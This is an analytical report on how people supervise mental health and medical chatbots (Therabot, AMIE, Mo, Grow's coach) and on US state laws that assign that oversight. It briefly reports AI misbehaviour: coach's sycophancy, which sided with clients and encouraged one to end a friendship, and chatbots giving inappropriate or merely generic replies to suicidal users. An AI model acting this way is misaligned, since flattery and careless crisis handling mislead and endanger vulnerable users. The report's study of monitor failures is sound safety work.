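The supervision matters more for the safety results than for the symptom results. Staff intervened at most 28 times among 106 people, so their calls and texts probably do not explain most of the average improvement. But the trial cannot show what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. Some participants might have called a hotline themselves or ignored the bad advice, while others might have come to serious harm. Researchers could learn more by comparing full review with lighter supervision, although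 a group with no safety staff at all would be hard to justify.

The researchers do not claim that Therabot is safe to use without supervision. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist and the study's first author, explained in Geisel School of Medicine's *Researchers Weigh the Use of AI for Mental Health* that nobody can guarantee how a generative model will respond in a particular situation, which is why it needs human oversight. He told Medscape that such chatbots don't necessarily need a prescription but do need human experts "until we have a good understanding of their safety and efficacy". On that view, close supervision could eventually become unnecessary.

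*Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (Dartmouth, 2026) reports that Therabot was in beta testing in July 2026, with several trials in clinical settings finishing or about to start. Heinz and Jacobson have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to release the technology under clinical standards for monitoring safety and outcomes. They still warn that generative AI can become dangerous to people in crisis if no clinician oversees it. The announcement does not specify whether staff would continue to read every reply.

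In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist* (2026), Heinz imagines a future use in which a patient leaves a therapy session with an exercise and a chatbot to guide them through it. The therapist would know the patient well, but would oversee the chatbot only if they had access to the conversations and time to read them. Some US states now require a licensed professional to be involved when AI takes part in therapy.

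### How other mental health chatbots compare

Therabot had unusually close supervision. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed 21 studies from 11 countries and judged its human review the most rigorous. Only a few of the other chatbots had people watching while patients used them:

- Limbic Care was part of group CBT in Britain's National Health Service, where clinicians supervised it and monitored conversations for harmful replies.
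- Clare had human moderators. Its filter deliberately flagged too much, so that a person would see doubtful cases.
- Emohaa also had moderators who monitored conversations and reviewed flagged content.
- VCounselor had trained counsellors who supervised its replies in real time during sessions.
- ExpandXR used AI characters in augmented reality to help people face situations they feared. A therapist observed throughout and could make the exercise easier or stop it.

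In another project, ComPeer, researchers kept in contact with participants, a lighter form of supervision. Most of the remaining studies reported no human monitoring during delivery. Many tested early prototypes, and some teams may have monitored more than they reported. Even so, a patient shouldn't assume that a clinician is monitoring a chatbot designed for mental health.

The chatbots also differed in what happened when a user was in crisis. Most commonly, the software directed the user to a helpline or emergency service. Clare also blocked the user from continuing with the app. Some studies gave only general advice to seek help elsewhere. When researchers sent simulated suicidal messages to HopeBot, a chatbot that screens for depression, it offered generic reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care.

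Clare and Therabot took opposite approaches to a user in danger. Blocking the app, as Clare did, prevents another bad reply, but it may leave the user with nobody to talk to if they don't call the helpline. Therabot's developers could more easily justify continuing the conversation because a staff member was trying to reach the user at the same time. A company that copied this design without the staff would take a much greater risk.

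Few of the studies would have detected harm reliably. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that only two of the 21 formally monitored adverse events, meaning unwanted incidents during treatment. These were the Therabot trial and a trial of the chatbot Woebot. The Woebot trial recorded no serious harm and four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover. None of the 21 defined what counted as an adverse event for a chatbot.

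That omission makes even the Therabot result hard to cite. Olisaeloka and colleagues treat the 13 inappropriate replies as adverse events. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of a CBT chatbot for students, says the same trial had none. Both descriptions may be defensible, since a bad reply does not necessarily harm anyone if staff correct it in time. But a reader who saw only the second would not know that staff had to step in.

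The student pilot also shows why being able to monitor is different from monitoring. Its therapists could read the exchanges and would have received an alert about harmful content, but no alert occurred, so the study provides no evidence of how quickly they would have responded. Staff who read every exchange don't depend on alerts, although Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that this can work at scale.

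### Physicians who supervise medical chatbots

Two studies of general medical chatbots set stricter time limits than the Therabot trial. In one, a physician watched each conversation live. In the other, a physician had 15 minutes to review each message.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. A hundred patients typed their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and it asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses. The patient shared their screen over a video call, and one of seven specially trained physicians watched, out of the patient's sight. The physician had to interrupt if any of these occurred:

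- an immediate concern that someone would come to harm
- significant distress caused by the conversation
- a potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop.

After each chat, the physician spoke to the patient to answer questions and correct any errors. No physician had to stop a conversation. Physicians made remarks to patients three times, twice about possible emergencies and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

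Zero stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but the true rate could still be up to about 3%. The arrangement also took a good deal of work. Many patients needed help with the technology, and about 7% of those enrolled could not finish because of problems with their devices. The next safeguard was for clinicians to read the AMIE transcript or summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned afterward, they reported having had no chance to do so.

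The other chatbot, Mo, belongs to the French health insurer Alan. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in the company's medical advice service, where members normally message a doctor. Mo answered patients directly, and a general practitioner (GP) had to rate each of its messages within 15 minutes. The lowest rating hid the message from the patient and required the GP to take over. A GP could also stop Mo at any time, and it could not then rejoin the conversation. When Mo had finished, the GP reviewed the whole exchange and wrote to the patient to confirm or add to the advice.

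During three weeks in 2024, Mo sent 1,265 messages. GPs rated 45 of them poor and hid three, none of which caused harm. They judged 95% of the 298 completed conversations good or excellent, and flagged one for potentially dangerous inaccuracies. Alan funded the study and the GPs worked in its service, so an independent panel might have rated Mo differently.

Alan tells its members that a doctor verifies every message within 15 minutes. The doctor reviews each message after it arrives, though a member might assume the review comes first. When Mo was involved, the median reply took 0.2 minutes, and patients typically answered in 1.1 minutes. Mo sent about four messages per conversation, so at that pace a conversation would last about five minutes and could end before the first review was due. In that case, the GP's message at the end is the main protection against bad advice.

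Requiring a doctor to approve each message before it is sent would close this gap, but patients would lose much of Mo's speed. When GPs answered patients without Mo, their median response time was 4.8 minutes.

| | Therabot | AMIE | Mo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervised? | Clinicians and researchers | A physician assigned to each chat | The GP assigned to each conversation |
| When did they see a reply? | After the patient received it | As the patient received it | Within 15 minutes of sending |
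| What could they do? | Call or text the patient, correct the advice, arrange care | Interrupt the chat, correct errors afterwards | Hide the message, stop Mo, take over |
| How often did they step in? | 15 times for safety and 13 times to correct a reply | No stops, three remarks | Three hidden messages |

The counts in the last row cannot be used to judge which chatbot was safest, because the staff had different rules for stepping in and the patients had different problems. Mo has the clearest assignment of responsibility. Lizée and colleagues state that it operates under the "supervision and responsibility" of the service's physicians, and each conversation is assigned to a GP, who must review it and write to the patient.

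Neither medical chatbot was meant for patients writing about suicide late at night. Brodeur and colleagues excluded mental health complaints and removed one participant whose chat turned out to be about one. Mo passed conversations with signs of mental distress to a human and ran only between 9 am and 11 pm. Therabot was available at any hour to people with depression, so its staff had a harder job than those overseeing the medical chatbots and less control over when they would be needed.

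## A coaching chatbot supervised by alerts and samples

Staff could read every reply in the Therabot trial because only 106 people had the app. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed mental health clinicians, offers a chatbot called "coach" to many more people. Most of their conversations are never read by a person. Software checks every conversation, alerts the client's own therapist to signs of danger, and helps company clinicians choose a sample to review afterwards.

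This is oversight by exception, in which people review only the cases that software flags or that are sampled at random. Engineers call this a human "on the loop", as opposed to a human "in the loop", who reviews every output.

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system worked over ten months and 352,649 conversations. Three of the five authors work for Grow, a fourth advises it, and the fifth collaborates with it on research. The paper is a useful account of the design, but not an independent test of whether the design keeps clients safe.

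### The three layers

Clients use coach between therapy sessions to practise skills, think through a difficult situation or decide what to raise with their therapist. According to Smalley's *Building coach*, an account from Grow's engineering team, only adults with a current or recent therapy appointment can use it. Every user therefore has a treating therapist, unlike many people who turn to a chatbot. *Responsible AI in mental health* (Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 80,000 clients used coach in its first five months.

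Scult and colleagues divide the oversight into three layers:

- Preventive design happens before release. Psychologists wrote instructions that forbid coach to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. Staff test new versions on simulated clients, such as one who asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals taking extra doses of a prescribed drug.
- Real-time monitoring happens during the conversation. A second AI model checks what the client writes and can stop the chat.
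- Continuous quality assurance happens afterwards. Software scores every conversation, and clinicians read some of them.

### One message through the system

Suppose a client opens coach at 11:40 on a Friday night and writes that they want to end their life.

1. Two language models process the message at the same time. One drafts coach's reply. The other, the safety model, looks for signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychosis, violence from a partner or a medical emergency.
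2. The app holds the reply until the safety model has finished. With no sign of danger, the client would receive the reply as usual. If the concern were moderate, coach would ask a follow-up question or suggest sources of help.
3. Because this message signals serious danger, the app pauses the conversation and shows crisis resources, including the 988 suicide lifeline.
4. An alert appears in the therapist's online portal. The therapist can read the conversation and decide whether the client may use coach again.

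Smalley adds that the company's own clinicians can restore access if they conclude that the safety model overreacted. Scult and colleagues mention only the therapist as someone who can restore it.

The safety check runs before coach replies, which is an advantage over later review by a clinician. But the safety model checks the client's words for signs of danger, so it may not stop a bad reply to a harmless question. If a client calmly asked about stopping an antidepressant, the main protection against wrong advice would be coach's instruction not to give such advice at all. Software also scores coach's replies during the conversation, but neither account describes a low score blocking a reply.

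No person takes part in the first three steps, so human oversight of this conversation starts only when someone opens the alert. Scult and colleagues summarize the human role in the real-time layer as designing the safety protocols, which the system then executes.

### What clinicians find by reading a sample

Grow's psychologists and clinical social workers prioritize conversations in which the safety model intervened. They also review a larger share of long conversations and those with low automated scores. They read a random sample of the rest to see what ordinary conversations look like.

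This work revealed two faults. First, the safety model treated some clients who described panic symptoms as being in crisis, and interrupted them unnecessarily. Grow adjusted the thresholds. Scult and colleagues report that false alarms fell and that the model still detected genuine danger, but they give no figures for either. The figures matter because a less sensitive alarm often misses more cases of genuine danger.

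The second fault was sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with the user. When clients complained about other people, coach took their side instead of helping them consider their own part in the conflict. In one of the company's invented test conversations, a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder, and within a few replies the chatbot is encouraging the client to end the friendship. Reviewers traced the fault in coach to its memory, which accumulated the client's version of events over many turns. Grow shortened the memory and measured an improvement, but the change also means coach retains less of what the client has told it.

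An alarm for suicidal messages would probably never have caught the sycophancy. Each reply could seem kind, and the client might well have liked it. Someone had to read many conversations to notice the pattern, which is the kind of systemic oversight Gaube and colleagues describe. On this evidence, sampling is a good way to improve a chatbot for its future users.

It is harder to know how much the sampling misses. Reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations with low automated scores as in the others. Scult and colleagues conclude that the scores capture "a substantial proportion" of quality problems. Whether that is true depends on how many conversations get low scores, which they don't report. If 10% did, and the fourfold ratio held across all conversations, the low-scoring ones would include only about 31% of the poor conversations. The software would have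 to give low scores to a fifth of all conversations to capture half of the poor ones.

### The case against reading everything

Scult and colleagues argue that having clinicians review every output fails at scale and may make patients less safe. They base this on research into vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, and write that even highly motivated people struggle to sustain it for more than 30 minutes. As a chatbot improves, its errors become rarer, so reviewers find it harder to stay alert for them.

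Their source is Norman Mackworth's classic 1950 report, *Researches on the Measurement of Human Performance*. Mackworth's subjects watched a clock hand for an occasional double jump, and anyone who looked away missed it. A clinician reading transcripts can stop, reread a passage and take a break, so the half-hour limit may not apply directly. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on checking AI output where errors have serious consequences, supports the broader point, noting that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. As an AI becomes more accurate, its errors become rarer, so checking for them can become more expensive.

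Scult and colleagues also claim that their approach reduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. They cite no study for this, but there is good evidence that the bias affects people who check every item. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. All but one physician sent at least one faulty reply, Medical Economics reports. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

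Experience only partly protects people from being misled by AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. Wrong suggestions were common, appearing in 12 of the last 40 cases, so boredom was probably not the main problem.

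These studies show that a clinician who reads every conversation will miss things, but not that reading less is safer. In the physician study, 13 to 15 of the 20 participants failed to deal adequately with an error, so five to seven succeeded. A reader who catches a quarter or a third of the errors still catches more than someone who never opens the conversation. Full review would reduce safety only if it made someone less careful elsewhere, for example by giving the company a reason to neglect its automated monitor. That could happen, but Scult and colleagues present no evidence that it does.

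People who review only exceptions have the same weaknesses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that on-the-loop monitoring also depends on vigilance, which fades over time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent and were often highly confident even when they had missed defects that caused no visible failure. Grow's reviewers could make similar mistakes, particularly if they see the automated score before forming their own view. Hiding the score until they have finished would be a simple precaution.

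### How much reading would it take?

The stronger argument for sampling is the time it would take to read every conversation. Scult and colleagues don't report how long a review takes, but if it takes ten minutes, reading all 352,649 conversations would take about 58,800 hours. If one clinician could read for 1,500 hours in ten months, Grow would need about 39 clinicians doing nothing else.

The total is more manageable if each therapist reads only their own clients' conversations. More than half of Grow's clinicians have at least one client who uses coach. Spread evenly over 12,500 therapists, the work would come to about three conversations a month each, or less than half an hour. The real distribution is surely uneven, and somebody would have to pay for the time. But the vigilance research is a poor argument against this version of full review, because a therapist who reads three conversations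 a month, all from people they know, is unlike a tired inspector going through hundreds of transcripts.

Reading at that pace would not protect the client on Friday night, because the therapist might not reach the conversation until the following week. Grow relies on the automated monitor for immediate danger.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Scult and colleagues don't report how many conversations the monitor paused, how many dangerous ones it missed or how many of its alerts were false. An invented example shows why these numbers matter. In it, 1 conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 95% of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others.

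| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 335 | 7,046 | 7,381 |
| No alert | 18 | 345,250 | 345,268 |
| Total | 353 | 352,296 | 352,649 |

The monitor would miss about 18 dangerous conversations in ten months. Fewer than 5% of its alerts would be for dangerous conversations, because harmless ones far outnumber them. About 7,000 times, a client who was in no danger would lose access to the coach until someone restored it.

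A better detection rate would reduce the misses but do little about the false alarms. If the monitor caught 99% of the dangerous conversations, it would miss about four, but still only 4.7% of alerts would be real. For about half to be real, Grow would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1%. Smalley explains that the company would rather occasionally frustrate a client with a false alarm than miss someone who needs help. That preference is sensible if someone responds properly to the alerts.

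In this example, a therapist would see fewer than one alert in ten months on average, so therapists would not face the constant alarms that wear down parents of children with insulin pumps. They might still draw the wrong lesson from the few alerts they see. For example, a therapist whose first two alerts were both about panic attacks may be slow to open the third.

Grow has published one figure on detection. In its launch announcement, Grow Therapy (2026) states that, according to its quality reviews, the safety system had correctly identified 99% of potential safety concerns "in relevant conversations". Grow doesn't define a relevant conversation there or say how many conversations staff reviewed. Reviewers can only count the misses they find, and these may be hard to find. In the example above, a random sample of 1,000 conversations without an alert would have about a 5% chance of including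 even one of the 18 dangerous ones. Smalley says Grow also uses another automated check to scan conversations for concerns the safety model has missed.

Other companies' figures are no easier to interpret. Talkspace, an online therapy company whose software scans clients' messages to their therapists, announced in 2023 that its suicide-risk model was 83% accurate. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a model detects a rare danger. In the invented example, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

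### What must the therapist do with an alert?

Hipgrave, Goldie and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing risks and benefits*, interviewed 23 mental health clinicians, most of them Australian, and showed them a video of a chatbot helping a fictional client. When the client mentioned feeling suicidal, the chatbot suggested calling a helpline. One participant asked, "who gets flagged to follow up on that?", which is a good question to ask of any monitoring system. Several others thought chatbots could help suicidal clients only if the chatbots were linked to services that could quickly connect the client to a person. The sample was small and many participants knew the interviewers, so the study can't show what clinicians in general believe.

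Grow's software alerts the treating therapist, but what the therapist then has to do is much less clear. Grow Therapy's guidance for therapists, *Clinical Risk Consultation Request*, describes a coach alert as "an opportunity to follow up" with the client and apply clinical judgment. It suggests next steps, such as a suicide risk assessment or a safety plan, but sets no deadline for opening the alert or contacting the client.

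The closest thing to a deadline is in Grow Therapy's *Grow Provider Standards*, which calls a reply to ordinary messages within 24 hours "an understandable expectation" and asks therapists to respond as soon as they can. The standards do not mention coach alerts. Scult and colleagues give no response times either, so people outside the company cannot tell whether therapists usually open an alert within an hour or just before the next session.

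Nights are a larger gap in oversight. Grow Therapy's *Coach*, a help page for therapists, confirms that the company doesn't monitor conversations live. Under Grow Therapy's *Informed Consent* (2025), therapists communicate with clients during scheduled appointments, and clients in an emergency must call 911 or go to a hospital. Therapists who are unsure what to do about a client can consult the company's clinical risk team, but the team usually answers in one or two business days and does not handle crises. One holiday notice said the team would be closed from 23 December to 5 January.

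For the client who wrote on Friday night, the only people available may therefore be the hotline's counsellors, who can help only if the client calls and have no access to the conversation with the coach. Ramotar and colleagues write that Grow's system routes "high-need situations" to human providers, but the therapist has to check the portal to see the alert, which might happen within minutes or not until Monday morning.

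Grow Therapy's *Use coach in the iOS mobile app* warns clients that coach is not a crisis tool and that nobody at the company monitors it in real time. A therapist quoted in the launch announcement tells her clients not to use it if they feel unsafe. Someone in a crisis may not follow these warnings, which is presumably why Grow built the monitor.

Two other companies assign the follow-up more definitely, although their alerts come from questionnaires instead of chats:

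- Modern Health's *What does the alert icon next to my client's name indicate?* tells therapists to contact the client within 72 hours and record the outcome. After two attempts without a reply, the therapist needs to do nothing more.
- Spring Health has a crisis team of licensed clinicians who work day and night and contact everyone whose answers suggest suicidal thoughts, as Graupensperger, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2025), in *Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes after Suicide Risk Screenings*, describe.

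A 72-hour limit would be far too slow for the client on Friday night, but it does make someone responsible for closing the alert. Spring Health's team offers much more protection, but reaching people is still difficult. Within 24 hours, the team made contact with 49% of the 6,131 people with a suicide-risk flag and 71% of those at immediate risk. The people it reached were less likely to report suicidal thoughts again over the next six months (17% against about 23%). Graupensperger and colleagues all worked for the company, and people who answer the phone may differ from those who don't, so the calls may not explain the whole difference.

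If a Grow therapist overlooks an alert and the client comes to harm, the company's documents place most of the responsibility on the therapist. Therapists are independent contractors who "retain full responsibility" for clinical decisions, including decisions about safety. Grow Therapy's *Terms of Service* (2026) state that users rely on the services at their sole risk, and limit the company's liability to $200 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. A court might not enforce all of this, but the therapist still answers for a monitor that the company designed, with thresholds the company sets.

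The therapist meets some of the conditions for effective oversight. They know the client, can read the conversation after an alert, can switch the coach off and can arrange more care. But when they aren't looking at the portal, they don't know that the danger exists. Grow could reduce this gap by setting a deadline for opening alerts and naming someone on duty to take over when the therapist doesn't respond.

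### Privacy and the second reader

A client may not want anyone to read what they tell a chatbot. The clinicians whom Hipgrave and colleagues interviewed rated their agreement that chatbots pose security and privacy risks at an average of 3.5 out of 4. More thorough oversight can make the problem worse, because it usually means more people see the conversations.

Scult and colleagues reply that Grow restricts access to whole conversations to designated quality reviewers and the client's treating therapist. Sampling also means company staff read fewer conversations than under full review. Grow's other descriptions of access are less consistent. Its help page for therapists says a small team may read messages "on rare occasions", but Ramotar and colleagues describe ongoing review of both flagged and randomly chosen conversations. Grow's privacy answers also list outside service providers among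 those who may have access to between-session data.

By default, therapists can read every message, but clients can hide the conversation by switching to a private mode. If the safety model detects a possible danger, it overrides this setting and the therapist receives the relevant messages.

Private mode may encourage clients to be more open with the chatbot, but it makes the therapist more dependent on the software. Someone who knows a client might notice over several weeks that the client has stopped mentioning friends or begun skipping meals. If these changes appear only in private mode and no message triggers an alert, the therapist won't see them.

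## US state laws that put a licensed therapist in charge

Grow Therapy decided for itself how much of its chatbot's work a therapist should supervise. In several US states, the law now partly determines this. Illinois passed a law in 2025 that makes licensed professionals responsible for any AI they use in therapy, and other states have followed. The Illinois law also bars therapists from letting AI treat their clients in conversation, however closely they watch it, so it does not make them supervisors of therapy chatbots.

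### What Illinois allows

The law is the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025. Its text, Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, distinguishes three kinds of work:

- Administrative support includes scheduling, billing and messages about logistics.
- Supplementary support includes keeping records and therapy notes, analysing anonymised data on clients' progress, and finding referrals.
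- Therapeutic communication is any interaction in a clinical or professional setting that aims to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental health concerns. Offering reassurance or empathy to a person in distress counts.

A licensed professional may use AI for administrative and supplementary support, but may not let it take part directly in therapeutic communication with a client, make independent therapeutic decisions, or "detect emotions or mental states". AI may generate a recommendation or treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it.

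Suppose a therapist uses software that writes up a session and proposes a plan of gradual exposure to crowded places. The therapist may keep the notes, and may use the plan after reading and approving it, but may not let the software message the client that evening to talk them through the first exercise.

Review and approval therefore make only one of the four restricted activities legal, and the other three remain prohibited even under supervision. An Illinois therapist who offered clients Therabot with the same staff supervision as in the trial would apparently still break the law.

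A lawyer could argue that the Act's ban on detecting mental states covers Grow's automated monitor, which checks what clients write for signs of suicidal thinking. The Act has no exception for safety monitors, though legislators may have had emotion-reading software in mind.

### What the therapist answers for

The professional must keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use" connected with the AI. If note-taking software records a suicide attempt that the client never mentioned, the therapist is responsible for the error, even if an employer chose the software.

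The Act makes it clear who is accountable but does little to make that person's oversight effective. It sets no deadline for a review, mandates no training in how the software fails, and does not require the therapist to record what they checked. This is a weakness because professionals often approve faulty drafts, as the physicians did in the simulation by Biro and colleagues.

A therapist who records or transcribes a session and uses AI for supplementary support, such as writing the notes, needs the client's consent. The therapist must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and why. The client must then agree in writing, on paper or electronically, and can later withdraw consent. Accepting a company's general terms of use or closing a pop-up window does not count as consent. The Act does not require consent for using AI to schedule appointments.

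The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each one, depending on the harm and the circumstances. Companies can face the penalty as well as individuals, because the Act forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

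### Who falls outside the Illinois Act

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction, and self-help materials that are available to the public and are not presented as therapy.

The Act has no specific exemption for general chatbots. They probably fall outside it because the companies behind them do not present them as therapy, but the boundary is uncertain. The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health, and many people use general chatbots for that purpose. If the Act does not cover these chatbots, an Illinois resident can have a conversation about panic attacks with one, with no licensed person involved, that their own therapist could not lawfully offer through software.

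It is also unclear whether the Act's limits on how a "licensed professional" may use AI apply to psychiatrists. They do not seem to, because the Act's definition of that term excludes physicians.

### Nevada and Utah

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) places its main restrictions on businesses that provide AI systems. They may not state or imply that a system can give professional mental health care, or call it a therapist, counsellor or doctor. They also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do something that would count as professional care if a person did it. Each violation can cost a business up to $15,000.

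Nevada clinicians may not use AI to provide care directly to patients. They may use it for administrative tasks, but must independently check the accuracy of its output for billing and session notes. Nevada seems to have no equivalent of the Illinois rule that lets AI draft a treatment plan for a therapist to approve. A clinician who breaks these rules is guilty of unprofessional conduct and faces discipline from their licensing board. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker.

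Utah took a more permissive approach. It allows mental health chatbots but regulates how companies run them, according to Moen (2026), *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey published by an app maker. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, whenever the user asks, and after the user has been away for seven days. The company may not sell users' health information or use what they type to target advertisements. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains an affirmative defence, a legal argument that can defeat a claim even when the alleged facts are true.

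Utah residents can therefore use products that Nevada would prohibit. The requirements in Moen's summary mainly keep them informed and protect their privacy, and none assigns a therapist to the conversation.

### The laws of 2026

More states passed laws on AI therapy in 2026, but counts differ. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) gives the list from Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication. Moen counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) names eight.

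| State | Ruder | Moen | Tobey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maine | Yes | No | Yes |
| Colorado | Yes | No | No |
| Utah | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delaware | No | No | Yes |

The lists differ partly because Moen includes only laws whose official text was available to read, which may explain why Maine and Delaware are missing. Much of the remaining difference comes from whether a list covers all regulation or only bans. Utah, for example, regulates mental health chatbots but does not prohibit them. Colorado restricts companies from presenting a chatbot as a health care provider, dietitian or attorney, but Tobey and colleagues class its law with those on companion chatbots.

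Even the five states on every list have quite different rules. Rhode Island copied the structure of the Illinois Act almost word for word in June 2026, according to Moen, and Vermont passed its own version the same month. Tennessee's law, in force since July 2026, is a single sentence that forbids advertising or representing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. A violation costs $5,000, and people can sue under the state's consumer protection law. A company could apparently still offer Tennessee residents a chatbot that teaches therapeutic exercises, as long as it made no claim about the chatbot's qualifications.

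As described, the laws in Illinois, Rhode Island and Vermont require a licensed professional to provide the therapy. Nevada's law has a similar effect because it keeps AI out of direct care. Tennessee's law protects people from a false claim but doesn't make anyone responsible for overseeing the chatbot.

### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed SB 903, a more flexible version of the Illinois Act, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. The votes were 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Ibarra's *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (2026) reports that the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy.

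The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces, would have prohibited five uses of AI "without review and approval by a licensed professional":

- making therapeutic decisions
- interacting directly with patients in psychotherapeutic communication
- generating recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses or treatment plans
- detecting emotions or mental states
- carrying out triage or screening.

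The words "without review and approval" would have allowed a chatbot to talk to patients if a licensed professional oversaw it. A chatbot could also have done so without that review if the FDA had approved or cleared it for the purpose and it complied with federal health privacy law. The bill did not specify whether a professional had to approve every reply before the patient saw it, so it is unclear whether a physician who reviews messages within 15 minutes of sending, as the general practitioners supervising Mo did, would have satisfied it.

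SB 903 also divided responsibility more carefully than the Illinois Act. The bill would have required therapists to use AI in a clinically appropriate way and ensure that anyone they supervised did the same. Employers who required or authorised a tool would have had to deploy it lawfully and direct the therapist to use it lawfully. If an employer required a tool and the violation came solely from a feature outside the therapist's control, the bill would not have subjected the therapist to discipline. This follows the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for outcomes they have some power over.

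Newsom objected that the restrictions were too broad, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening results, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The bill would have let software give a patient a standard questionnaire, add up the score and send it to a professional. But without a professional's approval, the software could not have used the score to advise the patient or decide how urgent their case was. A clinic that screened everyone who booked an appointment would have needed a professional to approve even the results that showed no cause for concern.

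Newsom did sign AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed clinicians and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment. He vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding an AI tool, on the same day as SB 903. As Nonalgorithmic points out, California has kept professional judgment with clinicians without adding the vetoed bills' protections for those who disagree with the software. Fear of an employer's reaction could discourage overrides, just as paperwork can.

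### Companion-chatbot laws and the duty to run a protocol

A separate group of laws, including California's SB 243, regulates companion chatbots. Tobey and colleagues compare twelve of them. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Legislators passed several of these laws after deaths that families blamed on chatbots.

The twelve laws place their duties on the company that offers the chatbot, which SB 243 calls the "operator". All twelve require the company to tell users that they are talking to AI. They also require a protocol for detecting when a user mentions suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring that user to a crisis service.

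None of the duties that Tobey and colleagues describe requires a person to read the conversation or answer the user. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon come closest, because they require protocols to include escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Escalation could mean bringing in a person, but Oregon's wording suggests that the AI itself responds. The company must use clinical expertise to establish how the AI provides "additional intervention" for someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Software can deliver this response, though a clinician may help design it. Hawaii's law refers to "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thinking, which also concerns the system's design.

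The individual statutes may contain further details, but a company could apparently meet the core requirements with automated detection and a hotline number, without anyone knowing that a particular user was in danger.

Children receive more protection. Most of the laws require tools that let parents manage privacy settings and screen time. These tools help parents limit use but may not show them a dangerous message. With narrow exceptions, Connecticut forbids a company from offering a companion chatbot to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of offering mental health services.

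California added another law, SB 1119, in September 2026. It requires independent child safety audits and lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, sue over violations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In October, New York enacted broader restrictions on how companion chatbots behave with children, as Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports. Audits are what Gaube and colleagues call compliance oversight. They can find a pattern of dangerous replies and force a company to correct it, but they do not put a person in the conversation as it happens.

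More rules are likely. Legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are seeking rules that would exempt some of their key products. Definitions matter because a company whose product falls outside them doesn't even need a protocol.

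### One wellness app under both kinds of law

A hypothetical app promises "a calmer mind". It chats with users about stress, remembers what they said last week and teaches exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Its advertisements never mention therapy, and no employee reads the conversations. A user tells the app that they no longer want to be alive.

In Illinois, the company would argue that the app is self-help, which the Act exempts if the product does not purport to offer therapy. The state could reply that a program responding to one person's troubles is more than self-help "material", and that its purpose is to improve mental health. The company seems to have the better argument as long as its marketing stays modest, but the Act's text does not settle the matter.

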